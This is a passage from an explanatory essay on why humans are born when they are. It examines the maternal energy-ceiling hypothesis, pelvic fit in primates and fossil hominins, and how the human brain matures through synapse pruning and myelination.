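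The timing of birth did not obviously follow scope either. In an American study with a late-pregnancy scope of about 1.86, the women gave birth at 39.1 weeks on average, although they had apparently never come near the ceiling. The four studies with a scope above 2.1 reported no preterm births, but this is weak evidence because researchers sometimes remove such births from their samples. One team excluded five women because they gave birth preterm. The meta-analysis also compares group averages, so a better test would be to measure each woman's scope and see whether it predicts when she gives birth.

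A defender of the EGG hypothesis could reply that women have different ceilings, perhaps 1.9 for one and 2.4 for another. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis untestable unless someone can measure a woman's ceiling independently of when she goes into labour.

Some of the 12 figures are rough. Two studies had no measurements from outside pregnancy, so the meta-analysis filled in averages from other wealthy countries. It also used standard values for tissue gain, although women in poorer countries may have put on less fat. The studies also measured energy use differently. Seven used doubly labelled water, in which people drink water containing rare isotopes and live normally while researchers track how fast the isotopes leave the body. Two others kept women in a sealed room and measured their breathing, which limits how active they can be. The meta-analysis left out a study of Gambian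 women partly for this reason. Those women used 1,545 kilocalories a day in the room, compared with 2,072 and 2,309 in two studies of Gambian women living normally. Leaving out the two remaining room studies as well would raise the share of figures above 2.1 from a third to 40 percent.

The data are too noisy to rule out a common ceiling. But the case for putting it near 2.1 came from a plateau in one small study, and most of the other studies have none.

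### How heavy the baby would have to be

The meta-analysis also examined how large a fetus must be for its energy needs to reach the ceiling. At a scope of 2.1, the British women would use about 760 kilocalories a day more than before pregnancy (2.1 × 1,446 − 2,275). The fetus uses energy to maintain its existing tissue and to grow, and growth takes roughly 5.7 kilocalories per gram.

In these calculations, an average fetus weighs 2.97 kg at week 36. The mean birth weight across the studies was 3.35 kg, so the fetus gains about 14 grams a day in its last four weeks and needs about 300 kilocalories a day by the end of pregnancy. To need 750 kilocalories a day, it would have to gain 69 grams a day and weigh 4.9 kg at birth.

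| Mother's ceiling (scope) | Fetal needs at birth (kcal per day) | Birth weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 294 | 3.34 kg |
| 1.9 | 427 | 3.8 kg |
| 2.1 | 749 | 4.9 kg |
| 2.3 | 1,050 | 5.9 kg |
| 2.5 | 1,350 | 6.9 kg |

An average baby corresponds to a ceiling of about 1.8, and the average woman in each of the 12 studies had already exceeded that ceiling.

This calculation is a little unfair to the EGG hypothesis because it assumes that the fetus accounts for all of the mother's extra energy use, when her own body also needs more energy during pregnancy. At week 36, the British women needed 628 kilocalories a day more than before pregnancy, of which the fetus needed about 383. If the other 245 stayed constant, the mother would reach 2.1 when the fetus needed only about 520. By the same growth figures, it would then weigh about 4.1 kg. That is a more plausible birth weight than 4.9 kg, but most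 babies are born well before they reach it.

Twins and triplets provide another check. Furness (2025), in *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth*, used records of all live births in the United States in 2022. Of single babies, 8.7 percent were preterm, compared with 61.3 percent of twins and 99.0 percent of triplets. The median weights were 3.30 kg for single babies, 2.42 kg for twins and 1.68 kg for triplets. At these medians, two twins weigh about 4.8 kg together and three triplets about 5.0 kg.

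The similarity of these totals suggests a limit on the total fetal weight a mother can carry, and Furness takes the earlier births as a sign that energy plays a part. However, a stretched womb could produce the same pattern, and doctors often choose to deliver twins and triplets early. The totals also raise a difficulty for the EGG hypothesis. If mothers can support nearly 5 kg of fetus, a single baby of 3.3 kg should leave them with energy to spare.

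### Newer estimates of the ceiling

Herman Pontzer, another of the researchers behind the EGG hypothesis, has since studied how much energy people can use over long periods. *Extreme events reveal an alimentary limit on sustained maximal human energy expenditure* (Thurber, Dugas and colleagues, 2019), a study he co-led, combined earlier data with measurements from a race across the United States. The runners covered about a marathon a day, six days a week, for 14 to 20 weeks. The average scope of three of them fell from 3.76 in the first week to 2.81 in the last. Part of this fall came from running less and losing weight, but their bodies also saved about 600 kilocalories a day in other ways.

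For events lasting more than half a day, the highest sustainable scope fell with duration along the line

scope = 8.78 − 2.73 × log₁₀(days).

At 280 days the line gives a limit of 2.10, but this is weaker support for the EGG hypothesis than it appears, because pregnancy was among the activities used to draw the line. The line also cannot continue indefinitely, since at 1,000 days it would put the limit below the resting rate. And it describes what people can sustain over a whole event, whereas a pregnant woman is near her peak only towards the end, and for an effort of 28 days the line allows 4.8.

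Thurber and colleagues put the long-term ceiling at about 2.5 times basal metabolic rate, and attribute it to how much food the body can absorb. People can exceed it temporarily by drawing on their reserves. Because pregnancy ends after nine months and mothers have usually stored fat, the ceiling is hard to treat as an absolute limit on pregnancy. Thurber and colleagues suggest only that the peak of about 2.2 times basal metabolic rate in pregnancy and breastfeeding "might constrain gestation length and fetal growth".

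Later estimates of the ceiling are also roughly 2.5. Best, Sadhir and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-endurance athletes and the metabolic ceiling*, estimated the energy use of 14 elite athletes, only two of them women, from their training records. The average scope was 2.43 over their hardest 30 weeks and 2.39 over 52 weeks. Four athletes exceeded 2.5, with a maximum of 2.74, so the ceiling is not perfectly rigid.

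Sadhir's dissertation, *Maternal Energetic Strategies During Pregnancy* (2025), which Pontzer supervised, tested the same limit in pregnant women. According to the Wenner-Gren Foundation's summary, the project followed 30 athletes and 20 other women, and none went above about 2.5. The athletes moved far more but used a similar amount of energy overall, and they seemed to compensate partly by gaining less fat. The summary reports no effect of the mothers' energy use on their babies, although Sadhir reports that athletes had smaller newborns. Either way, the results support a limited energy budget but do not show that reaching the limit starts labour.

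A higher ceiling makes the original argument harder to defend. If the British women could have reached a scope of 2.5, they had about 700 kilocalories a day to spare at week 36, more than twice what an average fetus needs at birth. The Dutch women, who had the lowest scope in pregnancy, reached 2.1 about five months after giving birth, while they were breastfeeding. They could evidently sustain more than they had used during pregnancy. Ellison's version fits these findings better than the EGG hypothesis does, because the placenta could limit the fetus's energy supply even when the mother has energy to spare.

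### What starts labour

The evidence for a bottleneck in the placenta has weakened, however. Ellison thought that fatty acids crossed it too slowly, but later experiments with labelled fatty acids, cited in *Take it to the limit*, found that they cross rapidly. The evidence for the hormonal trigger has weakened too. Ellison's model came from sheep, in which cortisol surges at the end of pregnancy, but humans have no such dramatic surge. A mother's cortisol level is also more than ten times that of the fetus, and much of her cortisol crosses the placenta, so rising cortisol in the fetus does not necessarily mean that the fetus is starving.

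Cordey, who also led the meta-analysis, tested the crossover in a separate study that used real data on energy use and growth to pair hypothetical mothers and fetuses. The pairs showed no consistent relation between energy and the timing of birth.

Human labour seems to have several triggers that can substitute for one another, including inflammation and a fall in the effect of progesterone, a hormone that maintains pregnancy. Furness suggests that this redundancy arose from an evolutionary conflict between mother and fetus. A fetus may benefit from staying in the womb slightly longer than is best for its mother, who also has to survive and have other children. Both influence when birth happens, and in the family studies Furness cites, the fetus's genes account for 11 to 35 percent of the variation in length of pregnancy and the mother's for 13 to 23 percent.

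On this view, energy could influence the timing of birth even without a ceiling, because a mother may do better to end a pregnancy while she still has reserves. Furness's direct evidence for the conflict is modest. In the American data, the mean pregnancy lasted 38.45 weeks, slightly less than the 39 to 40 weeks at which newborn deaths were least common. But preterm births pull the mean down, and the median of 39 weeks was within the safest range.

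The EGG hypothesis is still current. The 2026 review *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* presents both the mother's metabolism and her pelvis as constraints on when birth happens. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that a mother's energy supply affects how big her baby grows.

### Matching the baby to the pelvis

If energy mainly affects the baby's size, a mother who can grow a large baby also needs a pelvis that can deliver it. In *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis*, Wells, Bezerra and colleagues (2026) propose that these two capacities tend to develop together, an idea they call the metabolic coordination of childbirth hypothesis.

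Researchers scanned 68 women of South Asian ancestry in Britain, aged 20 to 28, none of whom had given birth. They measured the women's pelvises, organs, muscle and fat, and the energy they used at rest. Women with larger organs, more muscle and higher resting energy use tended to have larger pelvises. These correlations shrank substantially after the researchers allowed for height, so much of the relationship reflected overall body size. Height had a correlation of 0.64 with their main measure of pelvic size and 0.53 with their measure of organ and muscle mass.

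Body fat did not fit the pattern, because fatter women used more energy at rest but did not have larger pelvises. Fatter mothers also tend to have bigger newborns, so weight a woman gains in adulthood could make her baby larger without enlarging her pelvis. Wells and colleagues cite an analysis from India in which rising body mass index accounted for about a fifth of the increase in Caesareans over roughly a decade.

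Natural selection may have favoured this coordination, but tall people have large organs and large bones anyway, and the study's results fit both explanations. The women came from one population, were mostly students, and were not followed through pregnancy, so the study does not test the EGG hypothesis. It does suggest that comparing women is a difficult way to determine whether energy or the pelvis limits pregnancy, because women with a greater energy supply tend to have larger pelvises.

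### The month of birth and the years that follow

Even if the EGG hypothesis is right and the mother's energy supply alone prevents a longer pregnancy, this limit would account for only about seven months of development outside the womb, a small part of a long childhood.

Breastfeeding takes more of the mother's energy than pregnancy does, and the limit on her energy supply may well affect how fast a baby grows. But once the child can eat solid food, other people can provide energy that could previously reach it only through its mother. A limit on her metabolism therefore can't explain why a ten-year-old fed by several adults is still years from maturity.

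Dunsworth and colleagues describe human helplessness as a prolongation of fetal brain growth "irrespective of parturition", meaning that the brain would take a long time to mature whether the child was inside or outside the womb. The child's own energy budget might slow its growth, particularly if its brain uses a large share, but that would be a different constraint from the limit on the mother's energy supply that the EGG hypothesis proposes.

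## How early humans are born, compared with other species and fossil relatives

Researchers have cited both the birth canal and the mother's energy supply to explain why humans are born early. Whether humans really are born early depends on whether "early" refers to a short pregnancy, a small brain at birth, or a brain still at an early stage of development. A species' young can be born early by one standard but not the others.

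### A misleading percentage

The usual evidence that humans are born early is that a newborn's brain is a smaller percentage of its adult size in humans than in chimpanzees. But this percentage depends as much on the adult's brain as on the newborn's. A newborn brain of 375 cubic centimetres is 28 percent of an adult brain of 1,350, but 42 percent of an adult brain of 900. Two babies could be identical at birth, and the one whose brain later grew larger would still count as far less mature.

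Comparisons with more distant species also give odd results. In data on 140 species of placental mammals (the group that includes nearly all mammals except marsupials), rodents are born with about 25 percent of their adult brain size on average, and humans with slightly less. By this measure, a human baby is no more mature than a typical newborn rodent. Yet human babies can see and hear at birth, while newborn rats have closed eyes and ears.

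Across primates, newborn brain size rises roughly in proportion to adult brain size. The human percentage is low because adult human brains are larger than this pattern predicts, while newborn brains are not unusually small. In absolute terms, human newborns have large brains compared with newborn chimpanzees, whose brains are only about 160 cubic centimetres.

The researchers also estimated how much each trait had changed along every branch of the mammal family tree, and divided this by the change they would expect from random drift. A ratio near 1 means the trait changed about as much as expected. Since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, the newborn's brain has become larger (a ratio of 1.59) and pregnancy has become longer (1.66), both at a fairly ordinary pace. Over the same period, the share of adult brain size present at birth fell faster in humans than in any other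 mammal in the sample, mostly because the adult brain became larger.

The percentage of adult brain size reached at birth shows how much brain growth is still to come, which matters for a long childhood, but it is a poor guide to how developed a newborn primate is. Among the 44 primate species in the data, its correlation with the stage of brain development at birth was only 0.29, so it accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in that stage.

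### The length of pregnancy

Human pregnancy is not short by ape standards. In these data, it lasts about 275 days from conception, compared with 227 in chimpanzees and an estimated 245 in the last common ancestor of the two species. If something caused human babies to be born early, it did so while pregnancy was getting longer in the human lineage.

Larger animals tend to have longer pregnancies, so absolute length alone doesn't show whether human pregnancy is short. Some studies comparing humans with other primates find that human pregnancy is about as long as expected for our body size. Others find that it is shorter than expected, and that genes involved in birth may have evolved unusually fast in humans. The result depends partly on which species are included in the comparison. Even if human pregnancy is short for our body size, it could still be longer than our ancestors' pregnancies.

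Human newborns are also large, weighing about 6.0 percent as much as their mothers, compared with 3.9 percent in chimpanzees and 2.3 percent in gorillas. For this reason, *Humans are not unique* groups humans with precocial mammals when comparing difficult births, even though it accepts that human newborns are probably the most helpless of any primate. The review groups pigs with altricial species because pig births are more like theirs. Piglets have fur and can walk at birth, but they are tiny compared with the sow and come in large litters.

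### The event score

A more direct approach is to ask how much of brain development is complete at birth. Charvet, de Sousa and Vassilopoulos (2025), in *Translating time*, describe a method for comparing this across species. Researchers collect the dates of events in brain development, such as the formation of a group of nerve cells or the start of myelination (the insulating of nerve fibres). They average the order of these events across species and give each one an event score, from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest. Then they fit a line for each species:

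ln(days after conception) = a + b × event score

Developmental events happen in much the same order in all the mammals studied, but at a different pace. Because the line uses the logarithm of time, differences in pace lead to larger gaps in timing as development goes on. Humans and macaques reach similar points around 40 days after conception, but after that, events happen much later in humans.

The values of a and b depend on a species' adult brain mass and the length of its pregnancy. With human figures, the model gives a score of 0.695 at birth, which makes human newborns slightly less developed than those of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, whose scores range from 0.728 to 0.756. To be born at the same stage as the other great apes, humans would need an average pregnancy of 321 days, about six and a half weeks longer than now. The same calculation gives a range from roughly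 one extra month, to match the least developed of those apes, to roughly two, to match the most developed.

Few events in brain development happen in those weeks. The model from the comparison of 140 mammals was also applied to extinct hominins, the species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. Of 215 developmental events, only 13 fell before birth in some hominins and after birth in others. Twelve of these were the start of myelination in a particular part of the brain, and the other was the start of the period in which visual experience affects how strongly each eye drives the visual cortex. Only five or six of the 13 have scores between those of a newborn human and a newborn ape, and all of these are the start of myelination, for example in the hippocampus and in the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain.

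A few events could still matter a great deal, and the list includes only events whose timing researchers have established in several species. The scores at birth are also calculated from adult brain mass and pregnancy length, not from checking which events had happened in the brains of newborn apes. The model's rule that larger brains develop more slowly comes from data on 18 mammals. If the human brain departed from that rule, the estimate of 321 days would be wrong.

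Charvet and colleagues compared the timing of human and ape development in a way that relies less on this rule. They and others assembled 573 time points in humans and great apes, drawn from anatomy, behaviour and gene activity. When they plot human ages against ape ages, birth falls in line with the other events for both chimpanzees and gorillas. If birth had moved earlier in human evolution, it should be out of line. They conclude that humans and great apes are about equally mature at birth, except that some of the anatomy involved in moving around develops unusually slowly in humans.

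Here are the main measures side by side:

| Measure at birth | Humans | Other great apes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adult brain size | 25 to 28% | about 40% |
| Length of pregnancy | 275 days | 227 days in chimpanzees |
| Newborn's weight relative to its mother's | 6.0% | 2.3 to 4.8% |
| Event score | 0.695 | 0.728 to 0.756 |

Only the first row makes humans look very immature. The timing of brain growth suggests a smaller difference. The brain grows fastest before birth in precocial mammals and after birth in altricial ones. Humans follow the precocial pattern, but they are born closer to this peak in growth than other precocial species, so their brains are still growing quickly in the first year.

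### Why older estimates were so much longer

The event score suggests a pregnancy of 10.7 months. Dunsworth and colleagues' comparison with chimpanzees implied about 16 months, and Portmann estimated 21. These estimates differ because they use different criteria for how developed a newborn should be.

No length of pregnancy would make a human baby match a newborn chimpanzee on both brain size and event score. A human pregnancy would have to last 16 months for the baby to be born with 40 percent of its adult brain size, as a chimpanzee is. During the seven extra months, its brain would also pass many stages that a newborn chimpanzee has not reached. A baby born after 321 days would be as mature as a newborn ape by its event score, but it would have only about 31 percent of its adult brain size, assuming the brain grew steadily from 28 to 40 percent over those seven months.

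Portmann based his 21-month estimate for human gestation on a newborn that could stand and say a few words. Newborn chimpanzees cannot walk either, so this is a higher standard than chimpanzees meet.

Observations of behaviour support the smaller estimate. When researchers assessed captive chimpanzees in their first 30 days with a scale designed for human newborns, the chimpanzees differed from humans on only one of 25 traits, muscle tone. The other traits covered attention, arousal, movement and the ability to cope with disturbance. Later, chimpanzees are quicker to sit, stand, walk and climb, but fine hand movements and social behaviour develop at a similar pace in both species. Much of the apparent difference in maturity may therefore come from strength and large movements, where a baby's helplessness is most obvious.

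Even walking may not start late in humans, given the size of their brains. Across humans and other mammals, adult brain size predicts fairly well when the young begin to walk, so a species with a large brain can start walking late without having been born early.

The researchers who compared the 140 mammals also calculated how fast pregnancy would have had to lengthen to reach each estimate. The ratio of actual to expected change would be 3.5 for 10.7 months, 8.0 for 16 months and 9.9 for 21 months. Among living primates, the ratio for pregnancy length never exceeds 2.05. The researchers conclude that humans could not have evolved the longest of these pregnancies. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the share of adult brain size present at birth did change at a record pace in humans. But the calculation shows that the longer pregnancies are an odd standard for calling ours short,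 since no primate has evolved anything like them.

### Tight births in other primates

Washburn's argument assumed that humans have an unusually tight cephalopelvic fit, meaning that the newborn's head takes up most of the space in the mother's birth canal. This idea owes much to a diagram, based on 1940s work by the primatologist Adolph Schultz, that shows the heads of newborn primates as ovals inside their mothers' birth canals. In the diagram, the human head barely fits, while chimpanzee and gorilla heads have plenty of room.

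In *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) redrew the diagram using three-dimensional measurements of 130 female pelvises from 29 species. Schultz had measured the canal's depth to the top of the sacrum, which is the tightest point in humans. In other primates the sacrum sits higher, and a lower part of it restricts the opening. Measuring to that lower part reduced the estimated size of non-human primates' openings by 11 percent on average. Human babies also usually tuck in the chin and lead with the back of the head, while many monkeys are born face first. Both positions take up less room than the one Schultz assumed, in which the top of the forehead leads.

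After these corrections, humans still have the tightest fit of any ape, and the great apes still have roomy birth canals. But several other primates have a tighter fit than humans. Even when the baby is born face first, its head is 1.92 times the size of the canal's opening in squirrel monkeys and 1.87 times in cotton-top tamarins. Bushbabies, small nocturnal primates, also have a very tight fit.

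Most of these species are small, and small primates generally have a tighter fit. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues found that the ratio scales with the mother's weight to the power of −0.247, so a species ten times heavier has a ratio a little over half as large. Humans have an unusually tight fit for their size because newborns have large heads and mothers have smaller pelvic openings than expected from other apes of similar weight.

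Squirrel monkeys are a problem for the idea that a tight fit through the birth canal leads to early birth. Their newborns weigh 10 to 15 percent as much as their mothers and are well developed. Evolution seems to have favoured large, mature newborns despite the tight fit. Many infants may die as a result. In one captive colony, 16 percent of infants were stillborn and 34 percent died within 100 days, although captivity and other causes probably contributed.

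Squirrel monkeys can also widen the pelvis during labour. The ligaments relax and the hip bones separate, which doubles the area of the opening. The same process adds about 30 percent in baboons but very little in humans, so a limit that squirrel monkeys avoid by widening the pelvis might still apply to us. The monkeys therefore do not refute Washburn's argument, but they show that a tight fit alone is not enough to predict how mature a newborn will be.

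A tight fit between a newborn's head and its mother's pelvis does not necessarily make birth dangerous. Japanese macaques have a fairly tight fit, yet a study that monitored 281 of them over 27 years found no deaths of mothers or newborns linked to birth.

### The dispute over chimpanzees

A 2024 study concluded that a baby's head fits about as tightly through the mother's pelvis in chimpanzees as in humans, and that birth became gradually harder over the evolution of monkeys and apes. If so, upright walking and a large brain would have made an already difficult birth harder.

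That study placed the newborn's head in the middle of the canal and measured the smallest gap around it near the lower end of the sacrum. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues object that this part of the canal can widen during birth, as it does in humans when the sacrum swings back. They measured the entrance instead, where a ring of bone leaves little room for movement, and found that chimpanzees have more space than humans and most monkeys. Another recent study of ape birth canals also found a looser fit in chimpanzees.

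Nobody has measured how far a chimpanzee's sacrum moves during labour. If it hardly moves, the lower birth canal could be a bottleneck, and the 2024 study would be closer to the truth. For now, it is safer to compare species at the canal's entrance, where humans have the tightest fit among apes.

### Difficult birth in other mammals

*Humans are not unique* gathers reports of difficult births from 16 of the 19 orders of placental mammals, including reports from the wild in eight orders. Whales and manatees also have difficult births, though they have no complete bony pelvis, so upright walking cannot be a general explanation for the problem. In the wild, serious complications are reported in up to 3 percent of births in some species. The true rate is probably higher, because observers tend to notice only the worst cases.

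Difficult births are a major cause of death in some species. Birth complications accounted for 16 percent of adult female deaths during the breeding season in a well-studied colony of wild fur seals. Among pronghorn, a North American hoofed mammal, the figure was 7 to 13 percent. Nearly one in ten wild female spotted hyenas is thought to die giving birth for the first time. In three hunter-gatherer populations, 10 to 15 percent of deaths among women of reproductive age were related to pregnancy or birth. These numbers shouldn't be used to rank the species, because the human figure covers all complications of pregnancy and the animal figures cover only difficult births.

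Babies too large for the birth canal are mostly a problem in species with well-developed young, such as deer, cattle and humans. Altricial newborns, which are less developed, are small and rarely have this problem. Early birth might therefore be a way to avoid difficult births, but humans do not seem to have evolved far in this direction, since their babies are large and they have the same difficulties as other species with large newborns.

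### Simulated births of early hominins

Australopithecines, unlike living species, might show whether upright walking made babies helpless before human brains became large. These hominins lived in Africa between about four and two million years ago, walked upright, and had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. If their newborns already had small brains for an ape, upright walking would be a more likely cause of helplessness than a large adult brain.

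No one has found a newborn's skull to fit into one of the pelvises, so researchers have to estimate how large a newborn's brain was. It would have weighed about 180 grams if newborns had the usual primate share of adult brain size, and about 110 grams if they had the human share. In *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern*, Frémondière, Thollon and colleagues (2022) simulated births with these two brain sizes and one in between. They used seven reconstructions of three female pelvises, including that of Lucy, a skeleton from Ethiopia. In the simulations, gravity pulled a model of a fetal head through the pelvis, and the head turned and tilted as it met the bones.

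They then compared the narrowest gap between the head and the pelvis with the thickness of the soft tissue that has to fit into it. In living women, this tissue is about 9.5 to 12.6 mm thick when compressed, and they scaled it down to between 7.0 and 10.6 mm for the smaller australopithecines.

Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues (2024) ran a second test in *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation*, using data from 131 births at a hospital in Marseille. They took 36 measurements of each mother and baby and found the combinations that best separated natural births, births with instruments and Caesareans for stalled labour. They then applied the same analysis to six australopithecine reconstructions. The table shows how many births the two studies predicted would succeed.

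| Newborn's brain | Simulation, bones only | Simulation, with soft tissue | Comparison with human births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 g | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| 145 g | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| 110 g | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

Both studies conclude that australopithecine newborns were as helpless as human babies and had brains of about 110 grams, roughly 25 to 28 percent of the adult size. The most secure result is that the largest head was too big, since it could not fit through the pelvis even without soft tissue. The choice between 110 and 145 grams is much less secure. With the smallest head, the gap between bone and skull ranged from 3.9 to 8.6 mm. Five simulated births succeed if the soft tissue was 7 mm thick, but none do if it was 9 mm thick, which is near the middle of the estimated range. That thickness would imply that australopithecines could not have given birth at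 all.

The comparison with human births has a similar problem, since it predicts a Caesarean for three of the six pelvises even with the smallest head, with a probability of 83 to 85 percent. It favours a natural birth for the other three, but with a probability of only 53 to 63 percent. This may be because the pelvises were too different from the human ones used in the analysis. Lucy's pelvic entrance is outside the range of human variation. It is only 58 percent as deep as it is wide, compared with about 78 percent in living women. The Marseille women were also an unusual group, because doctors had scanned them for reasons such as a scarred womb or a suspected mismatch between the baby's head and the mother's pelvis.

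The inference from a small brain to a helpless baby is also weak. The percentage of adult brain size reached at birth is more informative here than it is for humans, because the adult brain was close to the size of an ape's. A newborn with a 110-gram brain would have had a smaller brain than a newborn chimpanzee, whose brain weighs about 155 grams. But the simulations limit only the size of the head, and a small brain could have grown slowly and been fairly mature at birth.

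The event-score model, by contrast, suggests that developmental events that happen before birth in other apes but after birth in humans still happened before birth in australopithecines, and moved past birth only in later hominins with larger brains. That result depends on an assumption about the length of pregnancy. The original estimates for fossil species ranged from 168 to 313 days, which seemed implausible, so the researchers compressed them to between 245 and 275 days. If australopithecine pregnancies were shorter than that, their babies would have been less mature than the model suggests. Australopithecines may have had helpless babies, but the pelvic evidence cannot establish that they did.

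### Neanderthal pelvises

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and probably faced the same difficulty at birth. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* compares three adult Neanderthal pelvises with those of 112 living people. Neanderthal birth canals were wider from side to side and shallower from front to back, but the difference in canal size between the sexes was similar to ours. The researchers infer that the size of the canal mattered more to evolution than its shape, and that the need for a large canal conflicted more with pelvic floor support than with efficient walking. Two females and one male are too few to show how much Neanderthals varied.

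The course of a birth is hard to infer from bones. An earlier reconstruction of a female pelvis from Tabun in Israel suggested that Neanderthal babies turned during birth, as human babies do. Another reconstruction of the same pelvis suggested that they came through sideways, but it left too little room for a Neanderthal newborn. The simulated australopithecine births need similar caution, since one pelvis has led to opposite conclusions.

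None of this evidence directly shows how mature Neanderthal newborns were. The event-score model predicts that they were born at about the same stage of development as modern humans, because their adult brains were similarly large.

### Flattened skulls

Another method uses the skull instead of the pelvis. Babies who often lie in the same position can develop a flattened or lopsided head, called deformational plagiocephaly, because their skulls are soft and their necks are too weak to move their heads. Some of the deformation can last into adulthood, so an adult skull may preserve evidence of helplessness in infancy.

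Popular Science's *Human newborns have been helpless for 1 million years* (2026) describes a study of skull deformation published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*. The anthropologist Yousuke Kaifu had the idea for the study after seeing a lopsided skull of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species from Indonesia. Kaifu and colleagues examined scans of 123 healthy infants, 385 human skulls from Japan between about 200 and 1,000 years old, and 996 skulls of great apes. They compared these with the *Homo floresiensis* skull and five skulls of *Homo erectus*, an extinct species with a larger brain than the australopithecines. Ape skulls varied little in how deformed they were, while human and fossil skulls varied much more.

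Kaifu concludes that helpless babies go back more than a million years, to the common ancestor of the two fossil species. The University of Tokyo's *Archaic human parents also had a hard time raising kids* (2026) adds that *Homo erectus* babies would have needed constant care from their parents. Earlier research had raised the same possibility. In *A neonatal perspective on Homo erectus brain growth*, Cofran and DeSilva (2015) studied the question by simulating brain growth from birth, though estimates of early brain growth in this species have long been disputed.

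The skulls are better evidence of how babies spent their time than of how mature their brains were. A young chimpanzee clings to its mother for months and rarely lies on its back, so its head might stay round even if its neck were weak. A flattened skull shows that a baby lay down or rested against something in one position for long periods. That suggests the baby could not cling, which is part of what makes human babies helpless. But a baby with a fairly mature brain and weak muscles might have the same skull. Six fossils is also a very small sample, and burial can distort bone, although Kaifu and colleagues judged that the *Homo floresiensis* skull was deformed during life.

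*Homo floresiensis* is the most surprising case because its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's. If its babies were helpless, a species can have such helpless babies without having large adult brains. *H. floresiensis* may have inherited this helplessness from a larger-brained ancestor, or upright walking may have changed the body so that babies could no longer cling. Under either explanation, newborns could be physically weak without the long brain growth seen in humans.

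### How far birth could move

We do not know when human babies would be born if neither the pelvis nor the mother's energy supply limited pregnancy, since selection might still favour birth at about nine months for other reasons. A reasonable guess is that birth could come roughly one or two months later, which is how much longer humans would need in the womb to reach the stage of brain development at which great apes are born.

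The average of six and a half weeks is less than 1 percent of the age at which women in foraging societies first give birth. A birth that much later could matter to the mother and to the baby, who would miss some weeks of contact with other people, but childhood would be almost as long.

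## Why the human brain takes two decades to mature

The brain is an obvious possible cause of long childhood, because parts of it keep developing for at least as long as childhood lasts. It could delay adulthood in two ways. A child's brain might use so much energy that the rest of the body has to grow slowly. Or the brain itself might mature slowly, either because it is large or because human neurons develop slowly regardless of their surroundings.

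### The order of construction

At birth, the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) has most of its neurons, already arranged in their proper layers. The remaining development is mainly wiring. Neurons grow branches called dendrites, which receive signals, and form synapses, the junctions through which they signal to each other. According to *Human brain evolution*, a review comparing humans with chimpanzees, both processes are fastest around birth. Myelination, the insulation of nerve fibres, has hardly begun, and only about 5 percent of the newborn's brain volume contains insulated fibres.

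The brain reaches adult volume at about age six, as *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* notes, but its synapses and myelin keep changing for much longer. The ages given below for synapse changes are for the human prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and is involved in planning and self-control.

| Process | Humans | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
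| Growth to adult volume | Until about 6 years | Also continues long after birth |
| Peak density of synapses | 1 to 2 years in an older count, 2½ to 7 in a newer one | Juvenile years |
| Pruning to the adult level | Until about 16 in the older count, about 30 in the newer one | After the juvenile peak |
| Myelination of the cortex | Past late adolescence | Until sexual maturity |

Human brain development differs most clearly from that of chimpanzees in its final stage, when myelination finishes later in humans. Myelin makes signals faster and more reliable, which helps distant regions of the brain coordinate. *Human brain evolution* leaves open whether this delay is a by-product of earlier changes in development or an adaptation that refines decision-making in early adulthood.

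Human brain development differs from a chimpanzee's in more than speed, however. In a small set of scans that followed individuals as they grew, white matter (the brain's bundles of fibres) expanded much faster in human infants than in chimpanzee infants. Synapses peak later in both species than in macaques. Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2014), in *In the Light of Evolution*, place the macaque peak in early infancy. A long period of synapse building, like long childhood itself, is therefore partly an ape trait.

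### More synapses than the brain will keep

Children have far more synapses than adults. For the older count in the table, summarised in *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases*, researchers used an electron microscope to examine the brains of 21 people who had died at ages from birth to 90. Synapse density in the prefrontal cortex peaked at about 50 percent above the adult average, fell until age 16 and then stayed level.

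Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, suspected that the decline lasted longer, because the older study had included only one brain from anyone between 15 and 32. Using a stain that makes individual neurons visible, they counted dendritic spines, the tiny knobs where many synapses form, along short stretches of dendrite in brains from people aged from newborn to 91. At the childhood peak, spines were two to three times as dense as in adults. On one type of neuron, which mostly connects different areas of the cortex, the decline began at seven to nine years on some branches but not until 17 on others. Density reached the adult level only at about 30.

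Dendrites reach their adult length at about age three, so the later fall in spine density reflects a real loss of spines. Exactly when the decline ends is less certain, because the main comparison was between 16 people over 30 and 11 people aged 15 months to 28 years, and only a few of those brains can have come from people in their twenties. The data also come from different people at different ages, and nobody has tracked the loss of spines in one person.

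The usual explanation for why the brain builds so many synapses and then removes half of them is that genes specify the wiring only roughly. The brain makes too many connections, and activity then determines which ones become stable. This would explain why people learn so much while they are losing synapses. *The Protracted Maturation of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal Neurons* adds that neurons are at their most plastic during this period of surplus and pruning.

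Pruning also happens in other mammals, though. *Maturational Changes in Prefrontal and Amygdala Circuits in Adolescence* describes the same rise and fall in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, rats and mice. In mice, it takes weeks. A mammal's brain may well need pruning by experience to work, but that doesn't explain why the process takes decades in humans.

The prefrontal cortex, often called the last brain region to mature, lags behind other regions mainly in the later stages of development. Synapses in the primate prefrontal cortex form at much the same pace as elsewhere, according to *Development of prefrontal cortex*. Petanjek and colleagues, drawing on other studies, report that the region produces the largest surplus of synapses and loses it most slowly. They also cite evidence that gene activity in the prefrontal cortex changes later in humans than in other primates. Somel, Franz and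 colleagues (2009) investigated this delay in *Transcriptional neoteny in the human brain* by comparing humans with chimpanzees and macaques.

### Whether the brain takes the body's fuel

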